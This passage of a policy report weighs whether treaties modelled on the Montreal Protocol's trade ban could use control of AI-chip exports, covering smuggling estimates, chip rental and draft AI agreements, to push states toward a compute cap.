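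It is harder to know whether the restriction or the offer led G42 to choose Nvidia over Huawei. Without the licence requirement, G42 could have bought from both, so the restriction made it choose. But the $1.5 billion and the partnership with Microsoft made choosing Nvidia more attractive. The Montreal Protocol presents the same problem, because its trade ban and Multilateral Fund influenced many of the same governments at once.

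The UAE's later gains had other causes too. The official explanation of the July decision, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), begins with the country's military help against Iran and its allies, including in a recent American operation. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, describes the UAE's system of controls on sensitive exports as strong, and mentions that an American export control officer works there. A poorer country with the same export controls but no military role might have waited much longer.

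Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This may have been a response to American pressure, but the United States imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia days later. Malaysia's government is also considering Huawei chips despite American warnings. China's plan to replace foreign chips did not visibly change after H200 sales reopened.

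None of the known Emirati or Saudi commitments limits what either country may train, though the American government has not published the detailed security conditions for the G42 and Humain sales. A host that switches from Huawei to Nvidia gets a better supplier, whereas one that accepts a compute cap would give up part of what it wanted the chips for. The Gulf deals therefore support the claim that access to chips has bargaining value, but they provide little evidence about whether that value is enough to secure consent to a cap.

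### Pax Silica has members but few obligations

Pax Silica is an American-led group of states that cooperate on the supply of AI chips and the materials, energy and factories behind them. The State Department launched it in December 2025. The first partners were Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, the UAE and Israel, according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* (2026). By the summer of 2026, 24 countries had signed its declaration, including the United States and the Philippines.

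Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would. It expresses an intention to cooperate, but does not create a common list of controlled goods, a rule on sales to outsiders or a guaranteed supply for members.

Ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration. The signatories reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government to choose its own. They also decided to set up working groups, whose proposed subjects include supply chains and security.

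The Netherlands is not on that list, although it controls the most concentrated step in chipmaking, and neither is Taiwan. Mondaq describes Taiwan as a "participating non-signatory" of the original declaration. Taiwan endorsed the declaration through a joint statement by the unofficial offices that it and the United States use in place of embassies. An informal group can include Taiwan this way without deciding whether it is a state.

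Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, three of the nine partners that signed with the United States, came under American restrictions that membership did not lift. At about the same time as the San Francisco meeting, the Commerce Department released the rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore. It also kept most Emirati companies under a licence requirement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip factories now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them, and that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised.

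The Montreal Protocol's trade ban stopped applying to a country once it joined. A government that joins Pax Silica has no assurance of a similar benefit, so the group's growth is weak evidence that states will join a club of chip suppliers to keep their access to chips.

### What allied governments can restrict

The United States could enforce much of a chip ban alone through the foreign direct product rule, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider using the rule broadly to be diplomatically and strategically risky. They also warn that if the United States denied chips to its allies, they could slow their cooperation on export controls and, in the worst case, lift their own controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China. A durable ban would therefore need the allies to restrict exports under their own laws.

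Several governments can already restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment under their own laws. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, lets a member state require licences for items not on the common EU list on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power in 2023 to extend controls beyond the most advanced chipmaking machines. The same year, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list and made exports to friendly countries easier than exports to China. In 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of companies that need special permission to receive sensitive goods.

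All three governments acted on security grounds. It would be harder to use the same laws against a peaceful country just because it rejected a compute cap. A Dutch official, for example, would struggle to argue that a Swiss hospital's data centre threatened public security. The parties to a chip treaty would probably have to pass new laws that made non-membership a ground for refusing exports. Parties to the Montreal Protocol did this, for example in the European regulation of 1994 and New Zealand's Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Act 1993. Such laws are routine once governments have agreed on a treaty, but they take time, and a parliament can reject them.

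### China's WTO complaint and the security exception

In December 2022 China began a dispute at the World Trade Organization over the American chip controls by requesting consultations, the first formal stage. It argued that the controls broke GATT's rules against export restrictions and discrimination between members. The United States replied that the controls concerned national security, which was not for the WTO to judge. The case does not appear to have reached a panel.

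The United States defends its chip export controls under GATT Article XXI, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or in other goods meant, directly or indirectly, to supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations".

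Governments disagree about the words "which it considers". The United States takes them to mean that a member decides for itself and no panel can review its decision. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in a case about Russia's restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine. It held that a panel could decide whether an emergency existed, and that the member had to invoke the exception in good faith. It accepted Russia's defence because relations between the two countries plainly amounted to an emergency. In December 2022 another panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no emergency that could justify them.

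Controls on chips for China fit the exception better than steel tariffs do, because military planners can use accelerators and the original rules explicitly targeted military and intelligence services. The H200 sales have made this argument harder to defend, since China could ask why chips that threaten essential American security become acceptable after a laboratory test and a 25 per cent tariff. The United States could answer that it still withholds its best chips.

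A WTO ruling against the United States would have little immediate effect, because the WTO's appeal body has had no members since 2020 and a losing government can block a panel's report by appealing to it. The United States did this after the steel ruling. Its allies are more exposed, because the EU, Japan and China have all joined an interim arrangement that hears appeals among its members. A Chinese complaint against Dutch or Japanese controls could therefore end in a binding decision.

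Article XXI is a poor basis for a ban on trade with all non-parties. A country such as Brazil is not at war with the suppliers, and its companies mostly want accelerators for ordinary business. The parties would have to argue that unrestricted AI training anywhere is an emergency in international relations, an argument no panel has considered. They might do better with GATT's general exceptions, which the ozone negotiators chose. A compute cap would have an advantage over American export controls, because the parties would be limiting their own AI development as well as other countries' purchases.

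### One government's decision or a published way in

Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, a state could regain the restricted trade by ratifying the treaty or by satisfying the parties that it complied with the treaty's rules. The state knew what it had to do, and no single government could add a condition or refuse its application.

A company in the UAE that wants approval today applies to the US Commerce Department, which judges each case by American security and foreign policy interests. The United States imposed a licence requirement on the country in 2023 and a national quota in January 2025. It dropped the quota four months later, before it had applied to anyone, and exempted some buyers from licensing in 2026. AI chips last perhaps three to six years, so the rules changed several times within the working life of one set of chips.

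Discretion has advantages for a supplier. The department can issue a final rule without prior notice or comment, so it can act within weeks of discovering that chips are reaching China through a new country. By contrast, the ozone parties often needed several years to agree on an amendment and bring it into force. A single government can also reward a host for partial cooperation, approve one company and refuse another, or withdraw its approval if the host breaks its promises. A treaty that guaranteed chips to every party would make it harder to deal with a government that joined in bad faith.

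The case for publishing the conditions for access to chips is strongest when suppliers want a demanding commitment from the host. A government that accepts inspectors and limits on its AI companies will want to know that it can then buy chips. If the supplier can later demand more investment, lower tariffs or military help, the host can rely less on the original promise and has more reason to look for Chinese chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also doubt that the United States has enough officials to handle dozens of separate negotiations and thousands of licence decisions well. The Biden administration took months to help broker the Microsoft deal with G42 alone.

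A treaty would also bind the suppliers, making their threat to withhold chips more credible. Barrett's explanation of the Montreal Protocol depends on outsiders expecting the members to carry out their trade ban. A host that saw the United States reopen chip sales to China in January 2026 could reasonably conclude that it might get a similar deal by waiting.

The two approaches can be combined. A treaty could set the conditions for membership and forbid parties to sell to non-parties, while national licensing offices checked individual buyers for signs of diversion. The United States already has the staff and the lists to check buyers. To make the treaty credible, it would have to give up its freedom to sell to a favoured non-party and to refuse sales to a party that met the conditions. So far it has not offered to give up either freedom.

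## Chip smuggling and the rental of chips across borders

American export controls have made it harder, but not impossible, for Chinese companies to get advanced AI chips. Smugglers have brought some into China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, which seemed to be legal until recently. A treaty that banned chip sales to non-parties would have to deal with both smuggling and rental.

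### How many chips have smugglers brought into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. Epoch compares it to the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

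Epoch averaged two calculations. One starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for allegations that might be false and for smuggling that nobody had discovered:

chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

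The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detected. If 100,000 chips from known cases reached China, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 400,000 at 25 per cent and a million at 10 per cent. Epoch's central assumption is about 25 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its calculation gave a median of 530,000.

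The other calculation starts with dealers inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

Earlier estimates were lower. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertisements implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria built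 on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of its method, so these figures are not independent checks on Epoch's.

The newest evidence is a gap in customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on accelerators at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly the price in the largest American prosecution, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Clerical errors may explain part of the gap, as with similar estimates of CFC smuggling in the 1990s.

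C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutes, including public ones.

### The Supermicro case and other prosecutions

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips into China. According to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers at the men's direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China.

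Epoch AI estimates that the full order contained about 80,000 accelerators, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 16,000 accelerators, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. A single buyer with all 16,000 could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China, because the Southeast Asian company could not store or use so many.

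One defendant, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts under an agreement dated 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). He must testify if prosecutors ask, and a court will sentence him in September 2027. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third man is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

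Other cases are much smaller. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using a front company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips for China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reported that at least 50 H200s reached China, along with other equipment. Epoch's table, which leaves out attempts known to have failed, lists only 400 older A100s for this case. A congressional committee's summary of what appears to be the same case names Thailand and Malaysia as transit countries. A plea deal in a separate case, involving the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

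Taiwan has also begun to prosecute. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China.

Almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations comes from Supermicro and one other company, Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued Megaspeed's equipment. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may be in China, though Epoch's model includes the possibility that none are.

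Megaspeed says it obeys export law. In November 2026, the Commerce Department placed it and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List of restricted buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Renting chips that stay abroad

A company can train a model on AI chips it does not possess by sending its data and code to a data centre in another country, paying for computing time, and downloading the result. Because the chips never enter the customer's country, customs officers cannot seize them.

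The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a deal worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it found its Chinese customer, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance also reportedly trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia.

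The rental market is far larger than the black market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. That is nearly 14 times Epoch's central estimate for smuggling, though they can be rented by customers from anywhere, most of whom are probably not Chinese.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 American rule restricted chip exports to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not expressly say whether this included selling a Chinese company time on the chips, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand for such rentals. The Commerce Department now maintains that the rule covered rental all along. WilmerHale describes a narrower version of this claim, in which the rule applies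 if a Chinese company bought the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

Even if INF Tech's 2,300 chips were each no faster than an H100, they would have about three times the computing power of the November 2026 rule's licensing threshold, which is about 750 H100s. A customer that stayed below the threshold would need almost four years for a run that 10,000 H100s could complete in 100 days.

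The November rule also counts access through intermediaries and adds together data centres that share work. It applies to chips already installed abroad, because the department treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. If a data centre cannot or will not explain who owns its customers, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign, as National Law Review notes. Six months earlier, BIS (2026), the department's export-control bureau, had told legitimate operators in guidance that they could keep using and servicing the chips they held until further notice.

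Congress may give these controls a firmer legal basis. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would explicitly let the department license and penalise remote access, but the Senate has not passed it. Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

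Rules based on ownership require suppliers to know who controls each customer, which can be hard to find out. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### What rental means for a ban based on the host state

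The American rule depends on who the customer is because it is meant to deny computing power to China, and a compute cap has a different purpose. If Malaysia joined a treaty and a company from a non-party rented 20,000 chips there, Malaysian inspectors could apply the cap to that company as they would to any other. The parties could therefore ban selling chips to non-party hosts but still let customers from non-parties rent chips inside the treaty area.

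Such a treaty would need a way to stop customers from splitting their work across countries to evade the cap. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ in Malaysia and another 6 × 10²⁵ in Japan for the same model. Neither host would see a breach, but the total is 20 per cent over the cap. The hosts would have to pool their records of who rents chips and how much computation each customer uses.

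Rental would also weaken the pressure to join. A non-party without accelerators could still develop AI on rented ones in other countries, whereas a non-party that lost its supply of CFCs could not run its refrigerators on another country's supply from a distance. The loss of local control and data-centre business might persuade some governments to join, but others would be content to rent.

Banning rental would restore that pressure but push customers towards hosts outside the treaty and towards Chinese chips. If the main aim is to enforce the cap, allowing rental seems better, because the chips remain where inspectors can reach them. The case for a ban is stronger if the parties want to bring in reluctant governments or do not trust one another's inspectors.

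### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, which Republicans and Democrats introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to know where their advanced chips are. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

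The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In early December, Congress was still working on the final text.

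The bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal the chip sends when it connects to a network. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes the signal as the hardest option to evade. A Washington research centre also found it to be the cheapest.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server:

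greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method requires each chip to prove its identity, because otherwise another chip could respond in its place.

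The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, replied that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could comply. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. A product Nvidia announced in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips is better evidence that it could comply. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the product could show which country the chips were in, but did not say whether this would work against smugglers.

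Nvidia has also argued that the problem is too small to justify such measures. In October 2026 it said the chip diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. According to Epoch AI, the alleged cases alone amount to about a quarter of the computing power China obtained by legal import or domestic production. Many of those allegations are unproven, but even if only half are true, the amount would be hard to call insignificant. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

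A location check cannot retrieve or disable a smuggled chip. Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. A similar requirement in a treaty would let suppliers cut off a host that left the treaty or broke its rules, whereas the ozone parties could not recall CFCs they had already sold. But a government might hesitate to build its AI industry on chips that a foreign state could shut down, and Huawei could use that concern to sell its own chips.

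### Registries and inspections

A registry would record each accelerator's serial number, owner and location, and would need updating whenever someone sold or moved the chip. Current American rules require only a small part of this. Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries added in November must file monthly reports that name the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, the product and the quantity. National Law Review's list of the reporting requirements does not include chips' serial numbers.

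ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government also needs identity checks on customers to enforce its existing policies. A registry of chips alone would not show who was renting them.

Inspections are useful only if inspectors can trust what they see. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants staged fake equipment to pass audits. A count of machines would be vulnerable to such deception, but a registry would let inspectors select individual chips and test them. If 10 per cent of a data centre's chips had gone missing, the chance that a random sample of 30 would reveal at least one missing chip is

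1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips even at a very large site, so a shortage of inspectors need not prevent effective inspection. It is harder to ensure that the registry is complete and that each chip's identity is difficult to copy.

Insiders might reveal violations that inspectors miss. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House.

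### How chip smuggling differs from CFC smuggling

| Feature | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Black-market price compared with the smuggler's cost | About 6 to 17 times | About 1.3 to 2 times |
| Value | Over $500 million for perhaps 38,000 tonnes in the peak year | $510 million for servers in one alleged scheme |
| Producers | Factories in many countries | A few designers, mostly using one Taiwanese manufacturer |
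| Identification | New and recycled gas look the same | Serial number on each product |
| Help from the maker after sale | None needed | Repairs and technical support |
| Resale at the destination | Illegal without the right permits | Legal in China |
| Detection from a distance | Measurements of the atmosphere | No equivalent |

The markup on chips is small, but the sums are large. In one case that Epoch lists, a broker resold chips worth $180 million for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent. A CFC smuggler needed a ship to move goods worth that much, while chips of the same value fit into a small air shipment. Customs officers therefore have fewer and smaller shipments to find.

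Supply is easier to control for chips than for ozone-depleting gases, because nearly every smuggled accelerator was first sold by Nvidia or a company that builds servers with its chips. Serial numbers can also link a seized chip to its first buyer, which was impossible with a cylinder of gas.

Buyers in China have paid well above the normal price for diverted Nvidia systems, even though Nvidia says it does not repair or support them and calls smuggling a losing proposition for that reason. In one case that Epoch cites, an order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Refusing support would probably deter more buyers if the chips also stopped working without regular authorisation.

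Chip export controls are harder to enforce because China does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States has restricted. By contrast, nearly all the countries that CFC smugglers supplied had agreed to phase out the chemicals, so their police could seize them and arrest the dealers. A non-party to a compute treaty would also have no obligation to help, so enforcement would fall to the supplier and transit states.

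Illegal producers of CFC-11 were eventually found because the gas escaped into the air. AI chips release nothing that identifies them from a distance, so the closest substitute is their electricity use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone with access to the grid's records. A few thousand chips need only a few megawatts, and neither satellite images nor electricity bills show whether those chips were smuggled.

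Smuggling is a greater problem for American export controls, which aim to keep every restricted chip out of China, than for a compute cap. Each smuggled tonne of CFC did the same damage wherever it ended up, but smuggled chips threaten the cap only if someone gathers tens of thousands of them in one place or links them across several sites. Dealers in China told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A few hundred chips would take years to complete a training run that 10,000 could finish in 100 days.

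## Draft agreements that would deny chips to non-parties

Three proposals would let states buy advanced AI chips only if they joined an AI agreement or met its rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a compute cap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states with approved AI regulation could import the best chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) outlines a package of safety rules, shared benefits and export controls that the United States and its allies would lead.

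All three proposals borrow mainly from nuclear arms control. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept safeguards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states comply. Scher and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as an example of a treaty that led Congress to restrict American industry. None of the proposals takes the Protocol's Article 4 as its model, although their rules resemble it.

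### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP under American and Chinese control

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The cap is lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used to train its V3 model. The drafters set it low because better training methods will keep making models at the cap more capable.

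The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts by consensus and could later admit other states. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. Each party would have 120 days to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and to move it to a facility that inspectors can monitor.

The treaty's rules on sales depend on the goods and the buyer:

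| Goods | Sale to another party | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the council's consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and their equipment | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation and tracking |

The rules are stricter for equipment than for chips because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. The last row covers anything made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes ordinary phone processors.

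A state qualifies by accepting the cap, the declarations and continuous monitoring. In return, it can buy chips to run existing AI models and train small ones. According to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, an incentive to join is that a member can make and own chips without a "protective response" from other states.

The proposed treaty would give parties a power the Montreal Protocol never gave its members. If a state inside or outside the treaty seemed to be building superintelligence, parties could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. The chip ban would therefore be only part of the pressure on non-parties.

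The drafters cite four precedents for the sales rules: the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Western export controls of the Cold War and the recent American controls on chips. They accept that these precedents show such rules are possible but don't show that the rules would work.

### Chips in return for certified regulation

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes risk assessments rather than a fixed cap. Governments would require them before the largest training runs, initially those above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and might eventually require approval. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and check whether states followed them. Parties to the Secure Chips Agreement could not export large quantities of the best chips to a state that had not met those safeguards. The parties could reassess the state if it later complied.

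The agreement would need only five active members at first: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. The export ban would cover leading-edge data-centre chips, which are about one in 400,000 of all chips, and the highly advanced equipment needed to make them.

Withholding chips is the last of Belfield's four phases. The suppliers would first register each chip, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then hold each company responsible for the chips in its custody, and later require security features in the chips. American export controls would continue throughout, preserving the suppliers' leverage while they built the agency.

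Belfield's case for joining is based partly on the fear of a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI companies with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. Supplier states that had regulated their own companies would have little reason to sell chips that would help a compute haven undercut them. The main precedent is Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on IAEA safeguards.

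### Chips for Peace

Members of O'Keefe's proposed agreement would regulate dangerous AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe ones and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. The proposal's title recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology.

Members would negotiate standards, an intergovernmental organisation would publish them, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would also assess one another. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, works in a similar way. A member that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of AI hardware and software.

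Most states willing to accept the terms could join. O'Keefe would begin with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and might later extend them to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models. Members might receive cheap access to AI models, computing capacity to run them, help adapting the models to local needs, or cash.

### How the terms compare with Article 4

| | Montreal Protocol | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | O'Keefe |
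|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Named chemicals and some products containing them | AI chips, other advanced chips and equipment, with details left to annexes | The best data-centre chips and the equipment for them | Chips and equipment, possibly cloud computing and model weights |
| Ban on imports from non-parties | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start of export ban | 1993 | When the treaty takes effect | Last of four phases, with no date | No date |
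| Compliant non-parties | Parties can exempt them | Exceptions possible, but no stated test | Must take part in the agency and meet its safeguards | Members set conditions together |
| Production technology | Parties discourage exports | Presumption of denial | Restricted along with chips | Restricted along with chips |
| Payments to poorer members | Multilateral Fund | No fund | Agency promotes access and shared benefits | Central commitment |

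All three proposals are stricter about production equipment than the ozone treaty was. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, even inside the treaty area.

The drafts lack an import ban like the one in Article 4, which made it unprofitable to move CFC production to non-parties by closing the parties' markets to their CFCs. A ban on importing chips would do little, because non-parties would make so few of them. A ban on buying AI services from non-parties would be a closer equivalent.

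A company could move to a non-party state, train a model above the cap and sell access to customers in party states. The chip ban makes this harder, but if the company gets enough chips anyway, the sales rules do not stop it from selling to those customers. Scher and colleagues would allow trade sanctions against a state that supported dangerous AI development, but parties would have to decide on them case by case. A standing ban on such sales would be hard to enforce because no one can tell from a model's answers how much computation went into its training, just as customs officers had trouble telling whether circuit boards had been cleaned with CFCs.

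Colombia kept its CFC trade in 1993 by showing that it complied with the ozone treaty. A state that showed it complied with the MIRI draft could ask for an exception, but it would not know what it had to prove, and either the United States or China could veto its request. Belfield's agreement has a clearer test. It is also stricter on members than Article 4, which did not ban trade with parties in breach. A participating state that failed Belfield's test would lose access to the best chips. A published exemption would also help the suppliers in a trade dispute. The ozone negotiators' advisers had relied on the treaty's exemption to argue that the ban was not discriminatory.

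Governments had more than five years between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and the start of its ban on exports to non-parties. Five years' notice of a chip ban would give undecided states time to stockpile chips. Starting the ban as soon as the treaty takes effect, as in the MIRI draft, avoids this stockpiling but would cut off a friendly state whose parliament needed another year to ratify.

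O'Keefe's proposal for payments comes closest to the Multilateral Fund, but it would share the gains from AI, whereas the Fund covers the cost of obeying the Montreal Protocol. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help design the programme, and warns that a state might take its share of chips and model weights and then break the agreement. That risk is a reason to provide benefits as services that members can cut off, such as access to a model in another country's data centre.

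### What each draft would do about Taiwan

Taiwan does not belong to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan make a similar declaration about AI and open its chip factories and data centres to inspectors.

Their sales rules would complicate this. The presumption of denial covers both non-party states and "entities outside a Party State", so no one would have to decide whether Taiwan is a state, the question that troubled British officials in 1993. But China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would be a party. In China's view, TSMC would be inside a party state, and China would be responsible for the company's compliance.

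TSMC also needs a steady supply of foreign chipmaking machines. Each sale of equipment for AI chips would need the council's consensus if Taiwan counted as a party, or an exception that any council member could veto if it counted as a non-party, so China could block the sale either way. The United States and Taiwan would be unlikely to accept that, so the treaty would need a separate guarantee of Taiwan's equipment supply. It would also need a promise from Taiwan about its exports, because the sales rules bind only parties.

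Belfield's agreement avoids a Chinese veto by starting without China. It still needs a legal form that Taiwan can use, since the other four suppliers do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state. O'Keefe counts Taiwan among the places that give the coalition its power over chip supply, but does not discuss Taiwan's status. The risk of a Chinese veto would return if the coalition later admitted China, which O'Keefe thinks may become necessary.

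### Data centres that party companies own abroad

Belfield's rule would prevent an American cloud company from sending a large shipment of its own chips to a data centre it owns in a non-party state. The ban depends on which state receives the chips, regardless of the owner's nationality.

The MIRI draft is less precise. It restricts sales and transfers to non-party states and to entities outside party states, but a company could argue that it was only moving property between its own buildings. The technical body would still have to approve the move, and it would probably refuse because the treaty's general aim is that only parties should own or operate such chips.

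Chips already in a non-party state are harder to control. The United States could forbid an American company to exceed the cap there, since each party must control training by entities in its jurisdiction. But inspectors could not enter without the host's permission, and the host might seize the chips. The draft requires a state that leaves the treaty to give up its larger clusters, but it has no matching procedure for a state that never joined. Requiring companies to bring their chips home by a fixed date would close part of this gap.

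O'Keefe's proposal could most easily accommodate party-owned data centres abroad, because members could jointly set the conditions on which non-members gain access. For example, they might allow a data centre if its owner accepted remote monitoring. Such an exception would let the host country keep much of its AI business without joining.

### Would access to chips make states join?

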